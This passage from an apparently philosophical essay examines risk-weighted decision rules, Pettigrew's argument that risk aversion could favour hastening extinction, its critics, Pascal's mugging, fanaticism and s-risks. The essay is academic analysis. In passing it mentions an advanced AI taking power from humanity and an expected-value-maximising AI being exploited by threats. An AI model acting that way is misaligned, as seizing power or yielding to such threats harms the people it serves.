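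The formula measures value relative to catastrophe, so catastrophe itself has a value of zero. The extension below is not in their article, but it follows from ordinary algebra if catastrophes can differ in value. Let L be the expected value if a catastrophe occurs. Total expected value is then PK + (1 − P)L, and the action changes it by

(P_x − P_b)(K_b − L_b) + P_x(K_x − K_b) + (1 − P_x)(L_x − L_b).

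The last term is the gain from making failure less bad, multiplied by the probability that failure still happens. Suppose the baseline has an 80% chance of a future worth 1, an 18% chance of extinction worth 0 and a 2% chance of a terrible future worth −20. The two bad outcomes have a total probability of 20%, so L_b is (0.02 × −20)/0.2 = −2. A project that halves the harm in the terrible future without changing the probabilities raises L to −1. The last term is then 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the other two are zero.

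Under maxipok, this project would be worthless. Yet in this example, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to success adds only 0.01, so eliminating the entire 18% risk would add 0.18. The comparison depends on the invented value of −20. If that value were −2, halving the harm would add only 0.02, the same as moving two percentage points from extinction to success.

The last term can also be negative. Suppose research on AI alignment raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, but makes the remaining failures more likely to be near misses, so L falls from −2 to −2.5. The first term is 0.02 × 3 = +0.06 and the last is 0.18 × −0.5 = −0.09, for a total of −0.03, so the research would lower expected value even though it would make catastrophe less likely.

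## Decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes

The calculations so far use expected value, which weights each outcome only by its probability. Many people would rather accept a lower average than risk a disaster, and it isn't obvious that they are mistaken. If such risk aversion is reasonable, someone could agree with an optimist about the good share, g, and the badness ratio, b, and still think that humanity's survival is a bad gamble.

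The simplest cautious rule is maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. In the three-outcome model, the worst outcome of any action that leaves some chance of survival is −b, while certain extinction has a value of 0. Maximin therefore ranks certain extinction above a 99.9999% chance of a good future with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad one. It is also little help in most real choices, because if no available action completely removes the risk of the worst outcome, a project that cuts that risk from 50% to 1% ranks no higher than doing nothing. A more plausible rule would give bad outcomes extra weight but still account for their probability.

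### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed one such rule, risk-weighted expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who cares only about pleasure and gets the same amount from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second trip has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems perfectly sensible.

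To calculate the risk-weighted expected utility of an option, start with the utility of its worst outcome. Then go up through the better outcomes in order, adding each increase in utility multiplied by a weight. Under expected utility, the weight is the probability p of doing at least that well. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is a "risk function" that rises from 0 to 1 as p does. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the result is

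u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂).

Pettigrew uses risk functions of the form r(p) = p^k. If k is 1, the rule matches expected utility, and a larger k means more risk aversion. The risky trip has a worst outcome of 0 species and a 50% chance of an extra 100, so it is worth 100 × 0.5^k. At k = 1.5 that is about 35 species, and Sheila prefers the safe trip for any k above about 1.03. A person with k = 1.5 would also take 72 species for certain over an 80% chance of 100, and 4 for certain over a 10% chance of 100. Pettigrew considers such a person only moderately risk-averse.

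Sheila doesn't think the hundredth bird is worth less than the first, so her caution doesn't come from how she values the outcomes. A suffering-focused view, by contrast, changes the utilities but not the probabilities.

The main evidence that people reason like this comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Mogensen (2022) gives a version in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both preferences maximise expected utility, but both fit Buchak's rule. For example, if utility is the square root of the prize in millions and r(p) = p², the certain $1 million is worth 1 and the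 first gamble about 0.992, while the 10% chance of $5 million is worth about 0.022 and the 11% chance of $1 million about 0.012.

This shows that people have such preferences, but not that the preferences are rational. Some decision theorists explain them by the regret a person would feel after giving up a guaranteed million and winning nothing. Pettigrew himself once argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak (2020) defended her theory in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, a reply to him and Rachael Briggs.

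Buchak sets a limit on how cautious a reasonable person can be. Mogensen reports that she thinks it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit. It makes r(0.5) equal to 1/6, which corresponds to a k of about 2.6. Maximin is far outside her limit, since it is the extreme case in which k grows without bound and r(p) falls to zero for every probability below 1.

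### Pettigrew's model of humanity's future

Pettigrew applies the rule to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that help ensure a long and good future. He models four possible futures and measures utility in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 10⁻² |
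| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

In both the long happy future and the long miserable one, about 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so b is 1. He stipulates the probabilities rather than estimating them from evidence. He makes the happy future a hundred times as likely as the miserable one because he grants the longtermist assumption that human welfare will keep improving.

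A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵, and the Quiet End Foundation, which seeks a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The other three futures keep their relative probabilities. The paper describes the change in extinction probability as one in ten thousand, but its formulas and results fit 10⁻⁵.

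Under expected utility, the Happy Future Fund is best and the Quiet End Foundation is worst. A donation to the fund adds roughly

10⁻⁵ × (10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁷) × 10¹⁹ ≈ 10⁹,

or a billion years of very happy life. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life. With a risk function of p^k and k above 1.5, the order reverses. The Quiet End Foundation then comes first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

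Pettigrew does not tell anyone to act on this ranking. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's account of value, or with consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes determines what is right. He takes no position on whether they would be right, and hopes only that people will think harder about the place of risk in moral decisions. Someone who accepted the ranking could still believe there are moral limits on acting on it.

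### Why the ranking reverses

The reversal happens mainly because risk aversion greatly reduces the weight of the best outcome, the happy future. At k = 1.5, that weight falls from 10⁻⁵ to (10⁻⁵)^1.5, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than a three-hundredth of the outcome's probability. The weight of the miserable future rises only from 10⁻⁷ to 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The turning point is at roughly k = 7/5, a value calculated here from Pettigrew's figures and not stated by him. Preventing extinction raises the probabilities of both long futures by the same small fraction, f. The weight of the happy future, p_good^k, then rises by about k × f × p_good^k, and the weight of the miserable future rises by about k × f × p_bad. Because the two utilities are equal and opposite, the gain is larger than the loss only if p_good^k is greater than p_bad. The two are equal when 10^(−5k)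 = 10⁻⁷, so k = 7/5. Including the middling future raises the turning point slightly, to about 1.41.

| k | p_good^k | p_bad | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 1.2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| 1.4 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.32 |
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 |

### How much depends on the stipulated numbers

Pettigrew tested the result by changing his assumptions. For k of at least 1.5, it held however he changed the probability of extinction, and it also held when the donation had a larger or smaller effect. In the approximation, f multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so the size of the effect makes no difference.

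Counting animals and digital minds doesn't help the Happy Future Fund either. They add happiness to the best future but also suffering to the worst, and people may keep neglecting them as they now neglect livestock. The result is more sensitive to goods that exist only in the happy future, such as great art and science. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund wins if these goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. At k = 1.6, it doesn't win even if they make that future 8 times as valuable.

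Pettigrew also let both charities spend some of the money on making the future better if humanity survives. In his calculation, this spending roughly doubles the probability of the happy future and divides the probability of the miserable one by a number n. At k = 1.5, a small n is enough for the Happy Future Fund to overtake its rival. At k = 1.7, n must be almost 5, and at k = 2, even n = 9 is too small.

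The most important assumption may be that the long happy future is so unlikely. In the three-outcome model with a risk function of p^k, a small reduction in the risk of extinction is an improvement only if

b < [g/(1 − g)] × (G/N)^(k − 1).

Here G is the probability of the good future and N is the probability that the bad one doesn't happen. The first factor is the threshold under expected value, and the second is the effect of risk aversion. The formula follows from applying Buchak's rule to the earlier table, though it isn't in Pettigrew's paper. In the earlier example, with g = 0.99 and a 90% chance of survival, G is 0.891 and N is 0.991, so at k = 1.5 the threshold for b falls only from 99 to about 94. In Pettigrew's model, G/N is about 10⁻⁵, so the same risk aversion cuts the threshold from 100 to about 0.32, which is below his b of 1.

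Moderate risk aversion therefore changes little for someone who thinks a very good future is likely if humanity survives, but it can reverse the ranking for someone who thinks such a future is unlikely and a middling one is probable. If the happy future had a probability of 10% and the miserable one 0.1%, the odds between them would still be 100 to 1, but the ranking would not reverse until k was about 3, which is higher than Buchak considers reasonable. If the miserable future in Pettigrew's own model had a probability of only 10⁻¹³, preventing extinction would remain the better choice at any reasonable k, because the gain from the middling future alone would outweigh the loss.

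### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by arguing that a decision should reflect the attitudes of the people it affects. He imagines that the leader of eight roped climbers must choose whether to turn back or attempt a section where a fall would badly injure the whole group. She can't consult the others, but she knows that five would go on and three would turn back, because they have different attitudes to the same risk. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

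Buchak's own principle for such cases is stricter. When choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, she would use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew objects that this would rule out a gamble even if the person had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing it. He prefers to combine the attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious, whenever a choice could cause harm. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so he argues that even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

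To illustrate how attitudes to risk could be combined, Pettigrew offers a weighted average of people's risk functions. With his own numbers, this could undo the reversal. Suppose risk-neutral people receive 2% of the weight and everyone else has k = 1.5. A one-in-100,000 chance of the happy future counts about 316 times as much for a risk-neutral person as for the others, so that 2% is enough to make preventing extinction the better choice again. Averaging the values of k would instead give 1.49 and leave the reversal in place. The argument therefore depends on a particular method of combining attitudes as well as a cautious population.

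In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all, except perhaps when someone acts as a legal proxy or an elected representative. On Buchak's view, an attitude to risk is a person's judgement about how to pursue their goals under uncertainty, not a fact about what is good for them, so a donor who wants to benefit them has little reason to adopt it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent better explains the climbing case. The same duty would allow a doctor to perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

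Future people create a further difficulty, because a choice made now can affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a woman can have a child in her twenties who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and who will grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child, who is certain to be merely satisfied but will love risk. The first child's attitude would favour waiting and the second child's would favour the gamble, so whichever child she has, she should have made the other choice.

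Judging each option by the attitudes of the people it would create could require a parent to raise a child in a slightly less pleasant place because children who grow up there come to enjoy risk, even though the chances of a happy life are the same in both places. Pettigrew anticipates part of this problem and suggests that a gamble is wrong if every population that might exist would be cautious enough to reject it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be so cautious, and the same puzzles arise if some are more cautious than others.

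Mogensen's objection concerns whether to add up people's welfare before or after applying the risk function. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function p². The flip raises total welfare from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so applying the risk function to the total favours the flip. But for each person, a half chance of 11 is worth only 0.5² × 11 = 2.75. Applying the risk function to each person's prospects and then adding the results gives 5.5 for the flip and 10 for leaving things alone.

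Pettigrew applies a combined risk function to total welfare, which in this example would impose the gamble on two people who both reject it. Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes supports the other order. But a consequentialist can't follow that order, since it can require choosing an outcome that is certain to be worse. It also can't be applied when people exist in only some of the possible futures, because someone who never exists has no welfare level to include. Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid this problem, but would leave almost nothing to say about the distant future.

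Another repair is to work out each person's prospects assuming they exist, and then apply the risk function again to the possible populations. Mogensen describes a case in which, under this rule, adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome of a gamble lowers the gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.55.

In response to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper, Pettigrew argued that the goodness of outcomes is a moral question and their probabilities are a question of evidence, so neither needs the consent of those affected. But he held that many risk functions are reasonable and nothing about the good itself favours one over another, so a decision-maker must justify the choice of risk function to other people, and can do so by combining their attitudes to risk. In the published version, Mogensen (2024) replies that a strict consequentialist would then be free to use any reasonable risk function.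 He thinks a duty to use the one that reflects other people's attitudes must come from respect for persons, and that anyone moved by such respect would also object to overriding a preference that everyone affected shares. Mogensen's objection is a serious problem for the claim that everyone must choose cautiously, but it doesn't affect the claim about donors who are risk-averse themselves.

### Whether caution favours hastening extinction

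Even a very cautious donor has better options than the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that people can work directly on the things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to move a given amount of probability from the miserable future to a middling or happy one than to extinction. On Pettigrew's numbers, extinction also appears to be an extremely inefficient way to reduce the danger, because it would have to become almost ten percentage points more likely to cut the probability of the miserable future by a tenth. Direct work would achieve the same cut by moving a probability of only 10⁻⁸.

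Direct work might be very difficult, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that such threats could return repeatedly over a long future. But they doubt that the peaceful ending in Pettigrew's model is possible, because too many people want children for humanity to die out by choice. Realistic attempts to hasten extinction would involve catastrophes such as war, extreme climate change or uncontrolled AI, and each could leave survivors in a worse world. For instance, an advanced AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone.

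In Pettigrew's model, even a tiny side effect of this kind would reverse the conclusion. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. If the attempt also raised that probability by one in a trillion in some other way, donating would be worse than doing nothing by the cautious donor's own standard.

Risk aversion weakens the option-value argument for keeping humanity alive. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets, Earth and a neighbour where civilisation has yet to emerge. There is a 30% chance that every surviving civilisation becomes a dystopia, worth −100 per planet, and a 70% chance that every one becomes a utopia, worth +100. For someone with a risk function of p², the gamble on one planet is worth −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2, so they would prefer each planet to be empty. Humanity can die out now or wait for a technology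 that has an even chance of working. If the technology works, humanity could prevent civilisation on the neighbouring planet before dying out itself.

Waiting seems better, since it might remove a second gamble that the risk-averse person considers unacceptable. But dying out now leaves the neighbour's gamble in place and is worth −2. Waiting produces a 15% chance of a dystopia, a 50% chance of two empty planets and a 35% chance of a utopia, which is worth

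−100 + 0.85² × 100 + 0.35² × 100 = −15.5.

Waiting halves the chances of both dystopia and utopia. Under p², halving the chance of utopia cuts its weight by three quarters, from 0.49 to about 0.12, while the weight of dystopia falls only from 0.51 to about 0.28. So the risk-averse person wants to prevent something, yet a chance of preventing it makes their prospects worse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to abandon risk-weighted expected utility.

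## Very small probabilities of very large harms

The long, miserable future that Pettigrew describes has a probability of one in ten million, but it is so bad that it can settle the choice for a cautious donor. Perhaps an outcome a trillion times less likely could too, if it were bad enough. Most people reject this reasoning once the probability is small enough, but it is surprisingly hard to do so consistently.

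### Pascal's mugging

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But on one common approach, hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe are more probable, and a very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3. The harm therefore grows much faster than the probability falls, and a strict maximiser of expected value should pay. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he worried that an AI programmed to maximise expected value would let such threats override everything at stake on Earth.

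*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaced the threat with a promise. The mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer is then worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet. Every value in the deal is finite, so objections to the infinite reward in Pascal's wager don't apply.

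The version in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) is closer to real arguments about existential risk. A stranger in a pub claims that the price of a pint would keep a vaccine factory running and save humanity from a coming plague. His listener puts the probability of the plague at one in a billion and, if the plague is real, the probability that the rest of the story is true at one in a million. If Earth could support ten quadrillion future lives, buying the pint saves ten lives on average. Even if humanity is 99% likely to die out early for some other reason, buying the pint still saves a tenth of a life on average.

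Someone who accepts such deals is a fanatic in the philosophical sense. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some larger finite value V such that that probability of V is better than v for certain. In its main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria or fund research that might, if the universe has the right structure, allow infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

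This definition depends only on differences in value, so it also applies to harms. Let the zero point be a future with an enormous amount of suffering, v a slight reduction in that suffering, and V its complete prevention. If the future is bad enough, a tiny chance of preventing all the suffering is better than the certainty of preventing a little.

### A chain of small steps

Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then that for a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and its probability by 0.999, so each looks like an improvement. But after 50,000 exchanges, the person is almost certain to die that night, with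 less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

The same chain works for harms. The first prospect is one year of suffering for sure, the second is a 99.9% chance of ten years, the third is a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each prospect seems worse than the one before, because a 0.1% fall in probability hardly makes up for ten times as much suffering. But if each step makes things worse, then after 50,000 steps, a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of suffering is worse than one year for sure, and a person should choose the sure year to avoid the tiny risk.

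Beckstead and Thomas call people who accept the conclusion of the chain reckless, which means nearly the same as fanatical. People who reject one of the steps are timid. At some point, a timid person would accept any increase in a harm in return for a slight fall in its probability. The only other response is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Each step could then make things worse without the last prospect being worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to deny transitivity, but they think their argument should make people slightly more confident that it is false.

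Under Buchak's rule for risk-averse choice, a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can still outweigh everything else, because the rule reduces the weight on that chance but keeps it above zero. Risk aversion makes the problem slightly worse for harms. With the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of the worst outcome counts about one and a half times as much as it does under expected value.

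### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is highly plausible compared with the alternatives. He doesn't trust the intuition against it, because people's judgements about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

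He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must turn down attractive exchanges like the devil's. On his account, their rankings will depend on events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt, and they will often fail to rank options the way they already know they would if they learned more. He doesn't assume in any of his arguments that expected value is the right rule.

Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas use it to construct a gamble with a 1/2 chance of one reward, a 1/4 chance of a much larger one, a 1/8 chance of a larger one still, and so on without end. If the rewards grow fast enough, the gamble is better than any of its possible results. A corresponding gamble on suffering would be worse than any of its possible results, so someone facing it would know in advance that any outcome would be good news.

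*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to absurd results, since they managed without it for almost all of history. This is a sensible way to deal with Pascal's mugger, but it leaves open how large the stakes in a decision about AI must be before the theory stops being useful.

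Fanaticism implies that for any given improbability, some harm is large enough to outweigh it. The worst AI future might not be that bad, so accepting fanaticism doesn't commit anyone to a particular AI wager. For example, if that future is 10²² times as bad as a utopia is good, a one-in-10³⁰ chance of it cancels only a hundred-millionth of the utopia's value.

### A floor as well as a ceiling

Expected value theory avoids recklessness about benefits only if there is a ceiling on how good outcomes can be, and recklessness about harms only if there is a floor on how bad they can be. A ceiling protects Pascal from Bostrom's mugger, who promises happiness, but not from Yudkowsky's, who threatens mass murder. Having a ceiling without a floor is also what can make the badness ratio, b, as large as 10²².

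Like MacAskill and Assadi, Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has a floor. One of their examples, changed here from happiness to misery, shows how strange the results can be. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of misery are already very close to the floor, and a fair coin decides what happens:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ years of misery | 1 hour of happiness |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ years of misery | 1 hour and 1 second of happiness |

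The extra misery in B barely lowers the value of the outcome, so the extra second of happiness can make B the better choice. A floor, like a ceiling, also makes the value of an act depend oddly on distant events. If other galaxies had already contained enough suffering, adding one more hell would hardly make the outcome worse.

Being unsure whether utility has a floor may not help either. Suppose someone ranks options by expected utility, and prefers one option to another whenever every moral view they find credible supports it and at least one does so strongly. Their utility function must then be a weighted sum of those views' utility functions. If one of these has no floor, the sum has none either, unless another view counts the same suffering as good. Beckstead and Thomas note that a person could avoid this by following only the moral view they find most credible, though that means ignoring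 all the others.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to resist the mugger is to treat any outcome with a probability below some cutoff as impossible. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. According to Beckstead and Thomas, the usual version fails because the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible cutoff, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cutoff.

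The same thing can happen with dangers from AI. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a future worse than extinction, each with a probability of 0.1%, and someone ignores anything below 0.5%. If they consider the routes one at a time, they will ignore all ten. But the probability that at least one occurs is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%,

which is twice the cutoff. The danger therefore counts if they list it as a single item but not if they list it as ten.

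Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ignores extremes of value. It ranks outcomes from worst to best, then leaves out the worst 0.5% and the best 0.5% of the probability, except to break ties. If the ten routes lead to equally bad futures, listing them differently no longer changes the result, and about half of the danger counts. But if some are worse than others and no two can occur together, the rule leaves out the five worst and keeps the five mildest. This is hard to defend when most of the expected harm may come from the worst cases.

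The results are even stranger near the cutoff. Someone who followed this rule would prefer a 0.499% chance of astronomical suffering to a 0.501% chance of one headache. The rule also still allows an unlikely harm to outweigh everything else if the harm is large enough and its probability is just above the cutoff.

Discounting also removes unlikely good outcomes. In Pettigrew's model, a cutoff of one in 10,000 eliminates both the long happy future and the long miserable one. That leaves only the middling future and extinction, so preventing extinction is the better choice however cautious the donor is.

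### Many routes to astronomical suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that s-risks are too probable to ignore, mainly because they could come about in many ways. Even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, for example, factory farming could still spread through space and oppressive governments could become permanent. The essay adds that mass suffering has happened before, that new technology creates new ways to cause it, and that a larger population would contain more potential victims.

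This is a good reply to someone who dismisses each scenario separately. But the essay doesn't give a probability for any of the routes, and we can't get one by counting them. Ten routes that each have a probability of one in a billion add up to only one in a hundred million. Splitting a scenario into several more specific ones also lengthens the list without changing the total probability.

The essay also assumes that the routes are independent without showing that they are. If ten routes each have a probability of 0.1%, the probability of at least one is 1% if no two can occur together, but only 0.1% if they always occur together. A shared cause may lower the total only slightly if the cause is fairly likely. Suppose all ten routes require humanity to settle space, which has a probability of 10%, and each then has an independent 1% chance. The total is 0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 0.96%.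 If they instead require a particular AI failure with a probability of 0.2%, and each then has an independent 50% chance, the total is about 0.2%, which is below the 0.5% cutoff.

A larger population makes s-risks more likely, but it doesn't necessarily make a worse-than-extinction future more likely. In a vast population, a disaster that affects only a tiny fraction could cause astronomical suffering, and the future could still be good on balance.

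### Remote harms on both sides

A common objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, perhaps including one who rewards only atheists. Similarly, for each improbable hell that an action might prevent, there may be another that it might cause. Suppose an action lowers the probability of one hell by x and raises that of another by y, and each would involve harm V. The action reduces expected harm by (x − y)V, so the two possibilities cancel exactly only if x and y are equal.

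Yudkowsky thinks this objection defeats Pascal's original wager but not the mugging, because the wager's infinite rewards are all the same size. In the mugging, 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, so the tiniest difference between x and y would outweigh everything else.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, reply that Pascal has no reason to expect more from paying than from refusing, since some other magical being might reward him for refusing. They think the mugger's trick is to draw attention only to the remote possibilities that favor paying, when equally remote ones favor refusing.

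Many small risks don't cancel in this way. A car journey has a tiny chance of making the climate worse and an even smaller chance of making it better. Hiller and Hasan also imagine that the mugger might knock Pascal out at any of a vast number of instants. Each possibility is extremely unlikely, but Pascal can make all of them less likely by moving away, which creates no matching danger.

It is less clear whether the mugger's word should count as evidence. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thinks it should, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan answer that someone with unlimited powers would have little need for the victim's wallet, so the demand is evidence that the powers aren't real. That makes the threat less likely to be real, but it doesn't show that refusing is as safe as paying if the powers do exist.

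Balfour's dialogue raises the same problem for everyday decisions. Pascal's descendant is choosing between two shops. On the way to one, he might collide with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. But shopping there would also help keep it in business, and its calming blue design might make a future leader less impulsive. He wants to treat the two possibilities as equally likely. The mugger replies that two far-fetched stories are unlikely to be equally plausible, and that even the smallest difference is enough to decide the choice for someone who maximises expected value. The mugger is right that not knowing which probability is larger differs from knowing that they are equal.

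Assuming that two opposing stories cancel out is still a reasonable default when both are invented and the evidence fits them equally well. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post uses the example of typing "QWERTYUIOP", which could conceivably cause vast suffering in some other world but could just as well prevent it.

The near-miss problem is different, because researchers can study both the harm that teaching an AI to care about suffering might prevent and the harm it might cause. OpenAI's accidentally reversed reward is a small piece of evidence about the harm it might cause, and there is no reason to assume that the two cancel out.

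### Infinite harm

Someone who is reckless about finite harms, and so thinks a tiny chance of a long enough hell is worse than some certain harm, will have trouble ignoring infinite harms. The same tiny chance of an endless hell must also be worse than that certain harm.

Multiplying by infinity also removes differences in probability. Half of minus infinity is minus infinity, and so is a trillionth of it. Beckstead and Thomas report that the philosopher Alan Hájek, in work on Pascal's wager, entertained the view that all prospects with some chance of an infinite reward are equally good. For infinitely bad outcomes, the equivalent view implies that cutting the probability from 50% to one in a trillion achieves nothing.

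Beckstead and Thomas reject Hájek's suggestion because a higher chance of an infinite reward should be better. By the same reasoning, a lower chance of hell should be better, but then even the smallest reduction in that chance outweighs every finite good. They imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, yet spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia. A civilisation that treated some hell as infinitely bad could similarly spend everything on guarding against it.

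An AI future could have infinite disvalue only if it lasted forever or contained infinitely many victims. Wilkinson cites work by Anders Sandberg arguing that two proposed ways of running computers forever probably wouldn't work in our universe. This does little to solve the problem for someone who uses infinite values, because any probability above zero still makes the expected disvalue infinite.

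### Which AI wagers are Pascalian

A wager is Pascalian if its defender could always preserve the conclusion by raising the stakes, however small the probability. High stakes alone don't make a wager Pascalian. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point and compares work on existential risk with voting.

The small size of one person's effect is a poor reason to call a wager Pascalian if there is good evidence that many people acting together can make a difference. Suppose that 10,000 people could together lower the probability of a worse-than-extinction future from 2% to 1%, an average reduction of one in a million per person. If they all ignored effects smaller than one in 100,000, none of them would do the work and the probability would stay at 2%.

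If someone has evidence that building a superintelligence could lead to a terrible future with a probability of a few per cent, or even one in a thousand, their choice about whether to build it is not Pascalian. People routinely accept and insure against risks of that size. But an argument that relies on a b of 10²² is close to Pascal's mugging, because it would still succeed at probabilities far too small for any evidence to support or rule out.

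Pettigrew's miserable future falls somewhere between the voter's case and Pascal's mugging. In his model, a donation changes the probability of that future by only about one in a trillion. A donor would be reasoning like a voter if they reached that figure by dividing the measured effect of a large programme among its supporters, but would be in much the same position as Pascal if they chose it only because zero seemed too confident.

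## Choosing when the probabilities are too vague to settle the sign

Expected value requires a probability for each outcome, and the evidence about the worst AI futures may be too weak to determine one. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks the evidence allows any good share, g, from 0.9 to 0.999 and any badness ratio, b, from 1 to 100. In the three-outcome model, survival is worth g − (1 − g)b. This is +0.998 when g is 0.999 and b is 1, but −9.1 when g is 0.9 and b is 100. Preventing extinction could therefore be very good or very harmful.

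Averaging over the ranges doesn't settle the sign, because there is more than one natural way to do it. If g and b are independent and every value in each range is equally likely, survival is worth about −1.6. But it is just as reasonable to assume that b is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and to treat the odds of a good future the same way. Survival is then worth about +0.5.

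### Rules for a range of probabilities

Some philosophers conclude that people in this position should use an imprecise probability, a range that covers every value the evidence allows, rather than a single number. The decision rule then has to work with the whole range.

To compare the main rules, suppose a donor can fund extinction work, fund s-risk work, or do nothing. Extinction work raises the chance of survival by 0.001, and s-risk work raises g by 0.00001. Assume that the chance of survival is 0.9 and that the range for b reflects only uncertainty about facts. The table gives the expected value of each option in thousandths of the value of a good future.

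| Option | Worst case | Best case | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction work | −9.1 | +0.998 | −4.05 |
| S-risk work | +0.018 | +0.909 | +0.46 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximality rules out an option only if some other option is better under every admissible probability. It rules out doing nothing, because s-risk work is always better. It allows both kinds of work, because extinction work is better when g is 0.999 and b is 1, and s-risk work is better when g is 0.9 and b is 100. If the only choice were between extinction work and doing nothing, maximality would allow either.

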